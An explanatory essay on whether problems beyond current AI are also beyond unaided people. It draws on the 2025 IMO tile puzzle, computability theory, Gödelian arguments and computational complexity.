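# How the Limits of AI Problem-Solving Relate to the Limits of Unaided Human Problem-Solving

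## What does it mean for a problem to be beyond an AI or beyond an unaided person?

AI systems fail at some problems, and so do people working without AI. The theory of computation and the study of human reasoning both address how far these failures overlap, and researchers have recently begun to study the overlap experimentally by giving people and machines the same tests. The strictest version of the question is whether unaided people must also fail at any problem the best current AI can't solve. The answer depends a good deal on what "can solve" means, as one competition puzzle shows.

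The puzzle was the last problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high-school students. A player lays rectangular tiles along the lines of a 2025-by-2025 grid, without overlap, so that every row and every column has exactly one bare square (IMO, 2025). The task is to find the smallest number of tiles that works. The answer is 2,112, though most people first guess 4,048, the number needed when the bare squares lie along the diagonal. A 4-by-4 grid shows how another arrangement can use fewer tiles. Leaving the diagonal bare takes six tiles there, but a pinwheel of four dominoes around a 2-by-2 tile takes only five. When the number of rows N is a perfect square, the minimum is N + 2√N − 3. It is hard to find the best arrangement and even harder to prove that no other uses fewer tiles.

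IMO's *Results* list 630 contestants from 110 countries that year. TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025) reports that six of them solved the puzzle completely and 569 scored zero on it. This count comes from a news digest, not an official table, but it is consistent with the five perfect overall scores reported in Tuoi Tre News' *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025). The contestants had pen and paper, nobody to talk to, and four and a half hours for this problem and two others. Many mathematicians would need longer than that for a single Olympiad problem, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, and most people could not solve one at all.

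No AI system solved it that July. Experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved the other five problems, but Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) infers from the marks that no system found even the number 2,112. Google's researchers later gave their model far more computation, and it still made no real progress, as Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, report. A newer version from January 2026 did find 2,112, without internet or tools, on an extreme computing budget. Its proof would have earned one to three points out of seven, because it leaned on a theorem that probably does not exist. The researchers then asked the model to rewrite the argument with school-level methods only, and on about a sixteenth of the computation it produced a correct proof. (The puzzle had been public for six months by then, and they do not claim that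 the model had never met it.)

Whether the puzzle was within AI's reach in January 2026 depends on what counts as solving it. Someone who wanted only the number would say it was, while a grader reading the first attempt would say it wasn't. A grader who accepted the second attempt would have to decide whether it was still the machine's own work, since a person who knew what the first draft lacked had written the new instructions. Someone who trusts only a proof that a computer has checked line by line would have had to wait until February, when lean-tom (2026) posted what seems to be the first complete one, at about 4,700 lines. The mathematician Terence Tao made the general point in July 2025 that AI capability is not a single quantity, but varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help a system gets and with how people report the results.

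### Solvers and budgets

An unaided human is a person or team working without AI. They may or may not have paper, colleagues or ordinary software, so anyone comparing them with an AI has to state which of these they have. Ordinary software includes proof assistants, which check mathematical arguments without using AI, but not chatbots.

The size of a team can matter more than its tools. In one test of visual puzzles, the average person got 66 percent right, while the pooled answers of five to ten people included a correct answer to every question. The difference can be larger in research mathematics. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a set of research problems, at least a couple of which had stayed open for years before the people who posed them solved them. OpenAI thinks a university department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of the set in a week.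 Nobody has tested this, but it is plausible, and it would mean that a problem that takes one solver years could take another only days.

Published human scores can therefore overstate or understate what unaided people can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the skilled people who provided the human scores for one group of tasks had eight hours each and access to AI tools, so their scores do not describe unaided humans. Conversely, people with too little time, inadequate tools or weak incentives score below their real ability, which makes the AI look stronger than it is. For this reason, developers following *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, state what time, tools and incentives their human test-takers had.

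Current AI means the strongest AI systems at a stated date, with a stated set of tools and running budget. The tools include the harness, which is the software that gives a model memory, access to tools and repeated attempts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another, a difference that could be mistaken for a change of model. Repeated attempts also make it harder to tell one solver from several. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, argued in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that a model which writes many solutions and submits the best resembles a group of students who work separately and hand in only their strongest paper, an option Olympiad contestants do not have.

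A budget is the time, memory, money and attempts that a solver may use. Time is the easiest part to report but the least informative for machines, because a model can follow many lines of reasoning at once. Google's system needed two to three days for four problems at the 2024 Olympiad, and its 2025 model solved five within the contestants' time limit, as Tuoi Tre News reported. But the IMO's president said that the organisation could not verify how much computation the AI companies had used. Money is a better common measure, though a rough one. In Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026), the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid calls the matter "an economic question" and describes attempts on research problems that cost almost $1,000 and ended in a wrong answer.

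A claim that a problem is beyond an AI or a person must specify the required reliability as well as the budget. One success in a hundred tries is enough for a user who can recognise the right answer, but nearly useless otherwise. Some measures include a reliability standard. The time horizon, for example, is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI system completes half the time.

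With a budget fixed, "cannot" can mean different things. A solver cannot do something in principle if no budget would ever be enough. The standard example is the halting problem, since no program can decide correctly, for every program and input, whether the run will ever stop. A solver cannot do something within a budget if it would succeed with more time or money than it has. Sometimes all anyone knows is that a solver has not done it yet, and a record of failures, however long, is not enough to establish which kind of "cannot" explains it. That was the case with the tile puzzle in July 2025. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team who graded at that Olympiad and blogs as vEnhance (2025), wrote in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that even the right arrangement was out of reach of existing models, and added "We'll see how much longer it stays that way." It stayed that way for about six months. By July 2026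 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, were reporting full marks on that year's Olympiad, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026).

For unaided humans, the difficult cases are problems they could solve, but only after years, decades or more than one lifetime of work. Riehl notes that an Olympiad paper takes nine hours, while a problem at the frontier of mathematics can take nine years. Such a problem is beyond people if they have one working week, but not if a whole profession has a century.

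### The inclusion claim

Any problem falls into one of four groups, depending on whether only a person, only an AI, both, or neither can solve it alone. The examples below are for December 2026 and assume a limit of about an hour. They compare one person working without AI to an AI with its usual tools, including a robot for physical tasks.

| | Unaided people can | Unaided people cannot |
|---|---|---|
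| **Current AI can** | Split a restaurant bill among six diners | Play chess better than the best human player |
| **Current AI cannot** | Make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, reliably and at the first try | Name next week's winning lottery numbers |

The chess entry comes from *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which points out that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest player ever, is weak compared with a program that is not especially hard to write. The coffee entry is an old test of Steve Wozniak's. It is the least certain of the four, because robots are improving and the entry could soon move up a row. Making coffee is also a physical task, so readers who count only problems whose answers can be written down will need a different example for that cell, which will be harder to find.

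The inclusion claim is that every problem beyond current AI is also beyond unaided humans. If it is true, the lower left cell of the table is empty. More exactly, for a fixed class of problems and a required reliability, let A be the set of problems that AI can solve at a given date within a given budget, and let H be the set that unaided humans can solve within their own budget. The claim is then that every problem in the class that is outside A is also outside H. This doesn't imply that every problem beyond unaided humans is beyond AI, so AI's superiority at chess is consistent with the claim.

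Everything in that statement must be specified, or the claim has no truth value. More computation enlarges A and makes the claim easier to satisfy, while more years or more colleagues enlarge H and make it harder. For example, the tile puzzle was a counterexample in July 2025 if the human side was the best Olympiad contestants, because six teenagers solved it and no AI did, but not if the human side was a typical adult. It was no longer a counterexample for the stronger AI systems of 2026, whichever humans they were compared with.

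The claim is equivalent to its contrapositive, that current AI can solve whatever unaided humans can solve (H is contained in A). This is close to a common definition of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) defines AGI as the intelligence of a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Goldfeder and colleagues reject nearly the same definition because, they argue, people are themselves specialists and make a poor standard of generality. Their objection is to the word "general", so it doesn't affect the comparison between A and H.

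Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds puzzle tests for AI, gave a version that comes even closer in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*: AGI has arrived when people can no longer come up with problems that humans can do and AI cannot. Kamradt calls this definition observational, and failing to find such a problem doesn't prove that none exists. The foundation's own puzzles illustrate the difference. A model scored 100 percent on the latest set in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. But when an earlier model came within a fraction of a percent of that score, ARC Prize declined to call it AGI, partly because the puzzles have fixed rules and goals and the world mostly does not.

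Other definitions are less demanding. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires only that an AI match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. An AI could do that and still fail the tile puzzle, as nearly all well-educated adults do. So a forecast that AGI will arrive by some year settles the inclusion claim only if the forecaster's "human" means the best people, or all people together, with the budgets they really have. Leaving people out of the definition does not help. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that no machine can solve every problem, because of cases like the halting problem, and that once someone narrows the class of problems, what counts as AGI depends entirely on the class they chose.

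The inclusion claim discussed so far is strict, so a single problem that people solve and AI does not is enough to refute it. The weak inclusion claim is only that AI failure makes human failure more likely. For problems drawn from some stated pool, this means P(people fail | AI fails) > P(people fail). The 2025 Olympiad counted against the strict claim and in favour of the weak one. The problem that the Google and OpenAI models missed was also by far the hardest for people. It is rated 50 on Chen's difficulty scale, while the other five are rated between 5 and 25.

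Six problems are a very small sample, however, and results from the weaker models of the time make the pattern less clear. Epoch AI notes that no publicly available model solved Problem 1, the easiest for people, in an independent test, while the only problem that any public model solved consistently was the one Chen rated second hardest. Olympiad problems also all come from one narrow kind of work. A broader set that included cooking and chess would bring in Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as moving around, are often hard for machines, and vice versa. The weak claim could well hold for competition mathematics but fail for everyday life.

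The difference between the strict and weak claims matters to forecasters because many plans treat people as the fallback when AI fails. If the strict claim held, giving unaided people a problem that AI had failed on, with the budget assumed, would waste their time. If only the weak claim holds, the fallback has some value, but less than people's general record suggests. For example, if people can solve half of the problems in some pool but only a tenth of those that AI has failed on, a forecaster who planned with the first figure would overrate the fallback by a factor of five.

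When both an unaided person and an AI can solve a problem, using AI can save time or money, and when only the AI can, it supplies an answer that people would otherwise lack. The lower right cell of the table contains problems that neither can solve alone, but a person working with an AI may still solve some of them.

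## Given unlimited time, could a person solve whatever a machine can?

Given an hour each, people and AI systems can solve different problems, as chess shows. Most of those differences disappear with unlimited time, because a patient person with enough paper can in principle work through any program a computer can run and reach the same answer. It is less clear whether people can solve anything no machine could, or whether someone who has worked through a program by hand has understood the result.

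### The clerk with squared paper

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. That year, in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, the British mathematician Alan Turing broke that work down into its smallest steps.

Turing's clerk writes symbols in the squares of a paper strip, like one row of a child's arithmetic book. There are finitely many symbols, since with infinitely many some would look too alike to tell apart. The clerk can take in only a few squares at a glance, just as hardly anyone can tell 9999999999999999 from 999999999999999 without counting. The clerk also has a finite number of "states of mind", which are roughly places in the instructions. The current state of mind and the symbols in view determine the next step, in which the clerk changes a symbol or looks at nearby squares, and may enter a new state of mind.

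A machine can do the same work if it has a tape, one internal setting for each state of mind, and a table of what to do in each case. Logicians now call such a machine a Turing machine. Turing then described a universal machine, which reads the description of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitates it step by step. An ordinary computer is a universal machine with limited memory. Turing wrote in 1948 that a person with paper, pencil, rubber and enough discipline is "in effect a universal machine".

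Turing also imagined a clerk who does one step at a sitting, then leaves and forgets everything. The work can still continue if the clerk ends each sitting by writing a note that explains how to do the next step and write the next note. Another clerk could follow the note, so the calculation could continue after the first clerk dies.

The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. A method is effective if it has finitely many exact instructions, reaches the right result in finitely many steps when followed without error, and requires no insight, ingenuity, or tools beyond paper and pencil. Turing thought nobody could prove the thesis, because "effective" is an informal notion, though some later logicians disagree. The main evidence for it is that every precise definition logicians have tried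 picks out the same class of functions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* stresses that the thesis is about people working by rote. It means that machines can do whatever such people can. The converse, that people can do whatever Turing machines can, is easier to show, because a Turing machine's program is already a list of instructions that a person can follow without insight. Today's AI systems run on ordinary digital computers, so a person could work through their programs too, rolling dice wherever a program needs a random number. The person would also need whatever the AI receives from outside, such as web pages or camera images. This argument would not cover a machine that could do more than any Turing machine, and whether physics allows one is an open question.

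### Thirty-two million years of arithmetic

Suppose a computation takes 10¹⁵ steps and a clerk does one step a second, day and night. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so the clerk needs about 32 million years.

This is a modest computation for an AI. A language model does about two arithmetic operations per active parameter (an adjustable number that it uses) for each word fragment it writes. With 100 billion active parameters, 10¹⁵ operations are enough for about 5,000 fragments, or an answer of under 4,000 words. Even if every operation, including multiplication, took only a second, the clerk would spend more than 6,000 years on each fragment. The parameters alone, written a thousand to a sheet, would fill 100 million sheets, a stack about ten kilometres high.

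More clerks would help only with steps that can be done at the same time. If the 10¹⁵ steps divided perfectly, eight billion people could finish in about 35 hours, but if each step depended on the one before, they would be no faster than a single clerk. At one mistake per million steps, they would make a billion mistakes, so they would have to check everything, probably several times. The task is still possible in principle, though an ability that takes 32 million years to use may not be worth much. Some computations are too long for machines as well.

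### A problem that defeats both

Unlimited time does not help with the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. If the program stops, running it will eventually show this, but a program still running after a million years may stop the next day or never. Turing's 1936 proof concerned a closely related question, whether a machine goes on printing digits forever, and Martin Davis formulated the halting version in the 1950s.

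Suppose that a program H could always determine correctly whether a given program stops on a given input. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. D runs for ever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if H's answer is "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever H answers about it. H is wrong in this case, so a program that is always right cannot exist.

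The proof also covers people who follow a fixed method. If a clerk had a rule book that settled every case, then by the Church-Turing thesis a machine could follow the same rules, and that machine would be H. So neither a machine nor a person following a fixed method can solve the halting problem, which is consistent with the inclusion claim. But people do not always follow a fixed method. Turing noted that one might be able to settle any given number of cases of his own problem, but that after enough of them "an essentially new method is necessary". Some philosophers think people can keep finding new methods where a machine could not.

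### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument that minds exceed machines comes from the philosopher J. R. Lucas. If it worked, the inclusion claim would be false for every AI that runs on a computer. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, started from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel had proved thirty years earlier:

1. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems. For any consistent system that includes simple arithmetic, one can construct a sentence G that amounts to "this sentence is not provable in this system".
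2. If the system could prove G, it could also refute G by checking that proof, and so would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, which means that G is true.
3. A machine has finitely many starting assumptions and kinds of operation. Written down, they are the axioms and rules of a formal system, and whatever the machine can produce as true is a theorem of that system.
4. So a consistent machine that does arithmetic cannot produce its own G as true, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
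5. Hence no machine can do everything that a mind can.

Adding G to the machine's axioms only creates a new machine with a new G. A routine that keeps adding such sentences doesn't help either, because the routine is itself a rule, and the enlarged system has its own G. Turing had objected in 1950 that a person who beats one machine has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas answered that the person doesn't need to. He argued that anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must be able to specify which machine, and that a person can beat each one specified.

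The main reply, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, challenges step 4. Gödel proved that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and machines can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent. If the system is supposed to be a complete description of the person's own reasoning, this means knowing that their own reasoning is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove the standard formula for its own consistency. If people are machines, the same restriction applies to them, and assuming that they can do better would be circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* reports a wide consensus that the arguments from Gödel fail.

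Lucas had anticipated the objection. He argued that people do contradict themselves, but they treat contradictions as mistakes and withdraw them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. People can also have good informal grounds for trusting their own reasoning, but such grounds can mislead. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* cites this episode against the idea that mathematicians are reliably right. It is also hard to see why only minds could have informal grounds for confidence.

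In 1994 the physicist Roger Penrose tried to derive a contradiction directly from the assumption that a system F captures all of his mathematical reasoning. He argued that he knows his reasoning is sound, so F must be sound, and so must F′, which is F plus the statement that he is F. He can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But under the assumption he is reasoning with exactly F′, which cannot prove that sentence, so he concluded that no such F exists. The philosopher David Chalmers thought the weakest step was Penrose's claim to know that his own reasoning is sound, which is a stronger form of the old assumption about consistency. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf drew a more modest conclusion from Gödel's theorem, that a person may be a machine but unable to find out which one. Gödel himself believed that the mind surpasses machines, but accepted that his theorems left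 open the possibility that some mathematical problems are unsolvable for people too.

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, disputes the usual reading of the second theorem. Artemov argues that the standard consistency formula covers more than real proofs, because it also ranges over "non-standard" numbers that encode no finite proof. Artemov instead proposes a procedure that takes any finite proof and shows, within arithmetic, that the proof does not end in a contradiction. A single further proof, also within arithmetic, establishes that the procedure always works. Artemov concludes that the Lucas-Penrose argument fails. That seems too strong, since G remains unprovable and the first half of step 4 still holds. But the result weakens Lucas's further claim that a machine cannot establish its own consistency.

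Lucas's argument applies poorly to language models, because they contradict themselves and so their assertions do not form a consistent system. A chatbot can also declare a Gödel sentence true as easily as a person can. The argument is stronger against an AI that never makes mistakes. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if its users assume that it is accurate. In the simplest case, someone writes a program that asks the AI whether the program itself halts. The program loops for ever if the AI answers yes, and otherwise stops. An accurate AI cannot answer yes, because that would make the answer false. So the program stops, and anyone who trusts the AI can prove that it does, although the AI can never give that answer.

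This is a narrow counterexample to the inclusion claim for an infallible AI. The human proof is only as reliable as the assumption that the AI is accurate, and a second AI told to make that assumption could give the same proof.

### Bringsjord and the busy beaver

The cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord has defended both a modest and a bold version of the view that people can solve problems that machines cannot. Both versions use the busy beaver problem, which is the problem of finding the longest row of 1s that a Turing machine with a given number of states can write on a blank tape before it halts. No program can compute the answer for every number of states. To find it for a particular number, researchers must work out which machines never halt, and some machines, called "holdouts", keep running without any sign of whether they will stop.

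People have settled many holdouts by looking at the patterns they make. Bringsjord and Clark's *For Problems Sufficiently Hard . . . AI Needs CogSci* describes "Christmas trees", machines that sweep back and forth along the tape and add one more copy of the same block each time. Once someone sees that the pattern must repeat, they can prove that the machine never stops. Bringsjord and Clark argue that AI researchers should imitate human reasoning on such problems, and they accept that this is compatible with minds being computers. They are right that people can solve particular cases of a problem that has no general solution, but machines can too. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that any five-state machine that halts does so within 47,176,870 steps. People supplied the ideas, and programs that recognise repeating patterns did much of the work of separating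 the machines that halt from those that don't.

Bringsjord and colleagues argue for the bold claim that people exceed Turing machines in *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds based on the busy beaver problem* (2005), though they intend the argument as "formidable, not conclusive". It assumes that people who have solved the busy beaver problem for machines with n states can always go on to solve it for n + 1. That is hard to believe, because programmers have built a machine with fewer than 750 states that halts only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict one another. To show that it runs for ever, people would have to establish that those axioms are consistent, which is the same kind of difficulty that Lucas faced.

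*The modal argument for hypercomputing minds* (2004) starts from the fact that we can imagine a person completing infinitely many steps in a finite time. But we can also imagine a machine doing this, if each step takes half as long as the one before. In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) notes that no proof that thinking is non-computable has won general acceptance. That doesn't show that thinking is computable, but it leaves little reason to expect a human advantage on these grounds.

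### Are some explanations closed to people?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that anyone or anything can understand. His argument is partly an analogy with computers. Once a computer is universal, a better one can only be faster or have more memory, and Deutsch thinks the same is true of minds that can create new explanations. If he is right, an AI could outdo people only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with paper and computers.

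The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people may be able to solve, from mysteries, which lie outside their abilities. A rat can learn many mazes but not one where the right turns follow the prime numbers. Chomsky argues that human minds are also biological organs, and that the structure that lets children learn language so quickly must also make other things hard or impossible. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued similarly in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that if a mind's inborn structure limits the concepts it can form, there will be thoughts it cannot have.

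The philosopher Colin McGinn named this idea cognitive closure in 1989 and applied it to consciousness. People learn about their experiences through introspection and about brains through observation, but neither method gives access to both. McGinn concluded that a perfectly natural property connects brains to experiences, but that people cannot discover it by either method.

The rat comparison is suggestive, but rats cannot write anything down or ask one another for help. Maarten Boudry, Michael Vlerick and Taner Edis centre their reply on this difference in *The End of Science?* (2020), distinguishing what a bare brain can do from what people can do with writing, mathematics, instruments and one another's help. Nobody can picture a curved four-dimensional space, yet physicists describe one accurately in equations and use it to make correct predictions. Boudry and colleagues argue that people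 can combine such tools without any obvious limit, so anyone who claims that a mystery is permanent should have to show that no combination would help.

That demand is reasonable, and McGinn's argument does not meet it. But Deutsch's optimism does not follow either, because even an endless supply of tools could all miss the same thing. Boudry and colleagues themselves distinguish representing something accurately from grasping it intuitively, and people may have to settle for accurate representation.

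### The ant with notebooks

People can run any program, but Gwern Branwen argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that this does not mean they can understand whatever an AI understands. Branwen imagines an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks. The ant could perhaps understand human civilisation, but the understanding would ultimately be "in its notebooks rather than itself". Branwen also asks how anyone would get the ant to use the notebooks well.

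Turing's forgetful clerk is in much the same position. A relay of clerks could spend 32 million years working through a program that proves a theorem and get the right answer, though each would have seen only a note and a few squares of paper, and might not even know that the work was about mathematics. Similarly, someone could check the computer-verified proof of the Olympiad tile puzzle by hand and become certain that the answer is 2,112 without noticing the pinwheel. But someone who has understood the pinwheel on a 4-by-4 grid can make a start on the 9-by-9 case, where the minimum is 12 tiles.

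The line between reproducing a solution and understanding it is not sharp. Mathematicians read long proofs one step at a time and rely on notes, yet many come to understand the proof. They do this by finding a few ideas small enough to keep in mind that explain why the steps are there. A machine's solution may not contain such ideas. If it doesn't, a person with unlimited time can still reproduce the answer, but more time alone will not make it easier to understand.

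## Does computational complexity hold people and machines back equally?

Given unlimited time, a person could carry out any computation that an AI can. Nobody has unlimited time, so in practice it matters how fast the work grows as a problem gets bigger, which computational complexity theory studies. People and machines face the same growth, but a machine can often get much further before the work becomes too much. Some writers on technology have nonetheless concluded from complexity theory that AI will never get far ahead of people, because the same steep growth would stop both.

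### The travelling salesman

A salesman wants the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Five cities allow 12 different round trips, which are easy to compare. Ten cities allow 181,440, and twenty allow about 6 × 10¹⁶, which would take a computer nearly two years to check at a billion trips a second.

In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp described a faster method than listing every trip. It finds the shortest route through each small group of cities and uses those routes to work out the larger groups. For n cities it takes roughly n²2ⁿ steps, or about 420 million for twenty cities. A computer doing a billion steps a second would finish in under half a second, while a clerk doing one step a second would take about 13 years. Each extra city still more than doubles the work.

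A method that takes 2ⁿ steps runs in exponential time, while one that takes n², n³, or any other fixed power of n runs in polynomial time. Doubling n multiplies n³ by eight but squares 2ⁿ. Complexity theorists usually call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time. Jack Edmonds proposed a standard of this kind in 1965, though Recht (2026) recounts in *Galactus the Devourer* that Edmonds also warned against applying it rigidly. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time but is far too slow to be useful.

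P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has evidence checkable in polynomial time. "Is there a round trip shorter than 1,000 kilometres?" is in NP because anyone given such a trip can add up the distances. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, and so is satisfiability, the problem of whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of "true" and "false" for its variables.

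As of late November 2026, nobody had settled whether P equals NP. If they differ, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time method. Most researchers expect that they do differ, and Bill Gasarch gives two reasons to think so in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people have looked for a fast method for satisfiability and failed, and such a method would also give fast methods for every other problem in NP. Gasarch finds the second reason more compelling, but neither is a proof.

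### The argument for a low ceiling

In two 2014 blog posts, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam argued that an AI could not improve itself to godlike levels in a short time, because most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That mind would be about 70 percent as intelligent as the AI, so each generation would be less intelligent than the one before.

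Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, similarly argued that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers. In his view, people who can work on such problems "need never fear for lack of work".

Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* fills in the steps that such arguments need:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
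2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the tasks are small.
3. The best agent can therefore handle only slightly larger tasks than other agents.
4. Handling slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. If each AI makes little difference, all AIs together make little difference.

It would follow that AI can change little. Branwen accepts the logic but thinks that the premises are false or doubtful.

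### Few tasks need a perfect answer every time

A proof that a problem is NP-hard is about methods that quickly give the exact answer for every possible input. Most practical tasks don't require all of that, which undermines the first two premises.

A few awkward inputs can make a method slow in the worst case, even if it is fast on nearly everything people want to solve. Researchers have found the provably shortest tour of 85,900 "cities", which were points on a computer chip. This took the equivalent of about 136 years on one processor, but the Held-Karp method would have needed more than 10²⁵⁰⁰⁰ steps. Satisfiability has turned out to be similarly manageable. Branwen cites a 2012 planning program that solved a satellite-scheduling problem with almost 20 million true-or-false variables in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time to translate the problem into logic.

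Accepting a nearly perfect answer helps even more. One simple way to improve a tour is to remove two legs, reconnect the pieces the other way round, keep the change if the tour gets shorter, and repeat. More elaborate versions of this method produced a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, and by 2007 researchers knew that its length was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible. They could establish this without finding the shortest tour, because dropping some of the problem's rules gives an easier problem whose best solution is never longer than the shortest real tour. The tour they found is about 7.5 million kilometres long, so it is at most about 3,600 kilometres longer than the shortest.

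Programs can also accept a tiny risk of error. To test whether a large number is prime, a program can run random checks, each of which misses a non-prime at most a quarter of the time. After 30 checks, the chance of a mistake is below one in 10¹⁸, so a hardware fault is more likely to cause a wrong answer.

Changing the task is sometimes easiest. If a warehouse robot navigates worse than a person, it can follow barcodes on the floor, and a self-driving car can use laser sensors that would only distract a human driver.

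Myhrvold notes that machines play chess and Go at superhuman levels, but this counts against the argument too. On boards of arbitrary size, both games are at least as hard as the problems that are supposed to hold machines back. Machines can still win because they only need to play better than their opponents, not perfectly. They have since made similar progress in mathematics, because a mathematician needs a proof of a particular theorem, not a method that finds every proof.

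The first premise is more plausible when someone has chosen the inputs to be hard. Cipher designers do this so that even a typical message is difficult to read without the key.

### How people find short tours

People also do well on the travelling salesman problem without solving it exactly. In *Human performance on the traveling salesman problem* (1996), the psychologists James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod gave volunteers maps of 10 or 20 points and asked them to find the shortest round trip through all of them. The volunteers' tours were close to the best known ones and on average better than 99.9 percent of random tours. They were also much better than those from three well-known simple computer methods.

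The difficulty of a map depended less on the total number of points than on how many lay inside its outline. This fits a strategy that relies on vision. A rubber band stretched around all the points would touch the outermost ones, and the shortest tour visits those in their order around the band. MacGregor and Ormerod thought that people begin with this outline and bend it inward to reach the remaining points. Iris van Rooij, Ulrike Stege and Alissa Schactman pointed out in 2003 that people may just avoid crossing their own path, since any tour without crossings also visits the outer points in that order. Avoiding crossings is a good rule because uncrossing two legs always shortens a tour on a flat map.

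Matthew Dry, Michael Lee and colleagues later used maps of 10 to 120 points and found that people's solution times grew roughly in proportion to the number of points. People's tours were good but often not the shortest, so this doesn't mean they have a fast method for solving an NP-hard problem. Randomly scattered points on a flat map are also much easier than the worst cases, and people would presumably lose most of their advantage if they had only a table of distances. Standard software finds the provably shortest tour on maps of this size within seconds. The studies therefore aren't a counterexample to the inclusion claim, but they show that people use shortcuts of their own to get around complexity.

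### What a billionfold speed advantage is worth

The third premise, that the best solver can handle only slightly larger problems, depends on how the number of steps needed grows with the size of the problem. Suppose a person does one step a second and a machine does a billion. In about 12 days, the person does a million steps and the machine does 10¹⁵.

| Steps needed for size n | Largest size for the person | Largest size for the machine |
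|---|---|---|
| n³ | 100 | 100,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 19 | 49 |
| n × (n − 1) × … × 1 | 9 | 17 |

If a machine is a billion times faster than a person and the number of steps grows as n³, the machine can solve problems 1,000 times larger in the same time, because 1,000 is the cube root of a billion. If the number of steps grows as 2ⁿ, the machine can add only about 30 to the problem size, because 2³⁰ is about a billion. That increase is the same whatever size the person can manage, so a limit of 1,000 would rise to about 1,030. The premise that complexity holds people and machines back equally is therefore about right for some exponential problems, provided there is no shortcut.

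But how much extra speed helps also depends on how fast the exponential cost grows. With a cost of 1.01ⁿ, the same speed advantage raises the largest solvable size by about 2,080. Even a smaller gain can matter, since being able to plan the best route for 49 stops instead of 19 would be a substantial improvement for a delivery company.

P and NP reveal little about such differences because complexity theorists deliberately ignore constant factors. They treat a method that takes 1,000n³ steps as equal to one that takes n³, though the first is a thousand times slower. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, argued that if P and NP differ, this limits every ordinary digital computer and plausibly human brains as well, so it does not separate people from machines. To outdo people, robots would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that people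 inherited from evolution, not a fast method for every NP problem.

A result from October 2026 shows how much theory and practice can differ. Many proofs about hard problems had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a basic form of satisfiability with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. An OpenAI model proved this false by finding a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own proof soon afterwards, and within about a month Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had developed a simpler 18-page proof with help from ChatGPT, according to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

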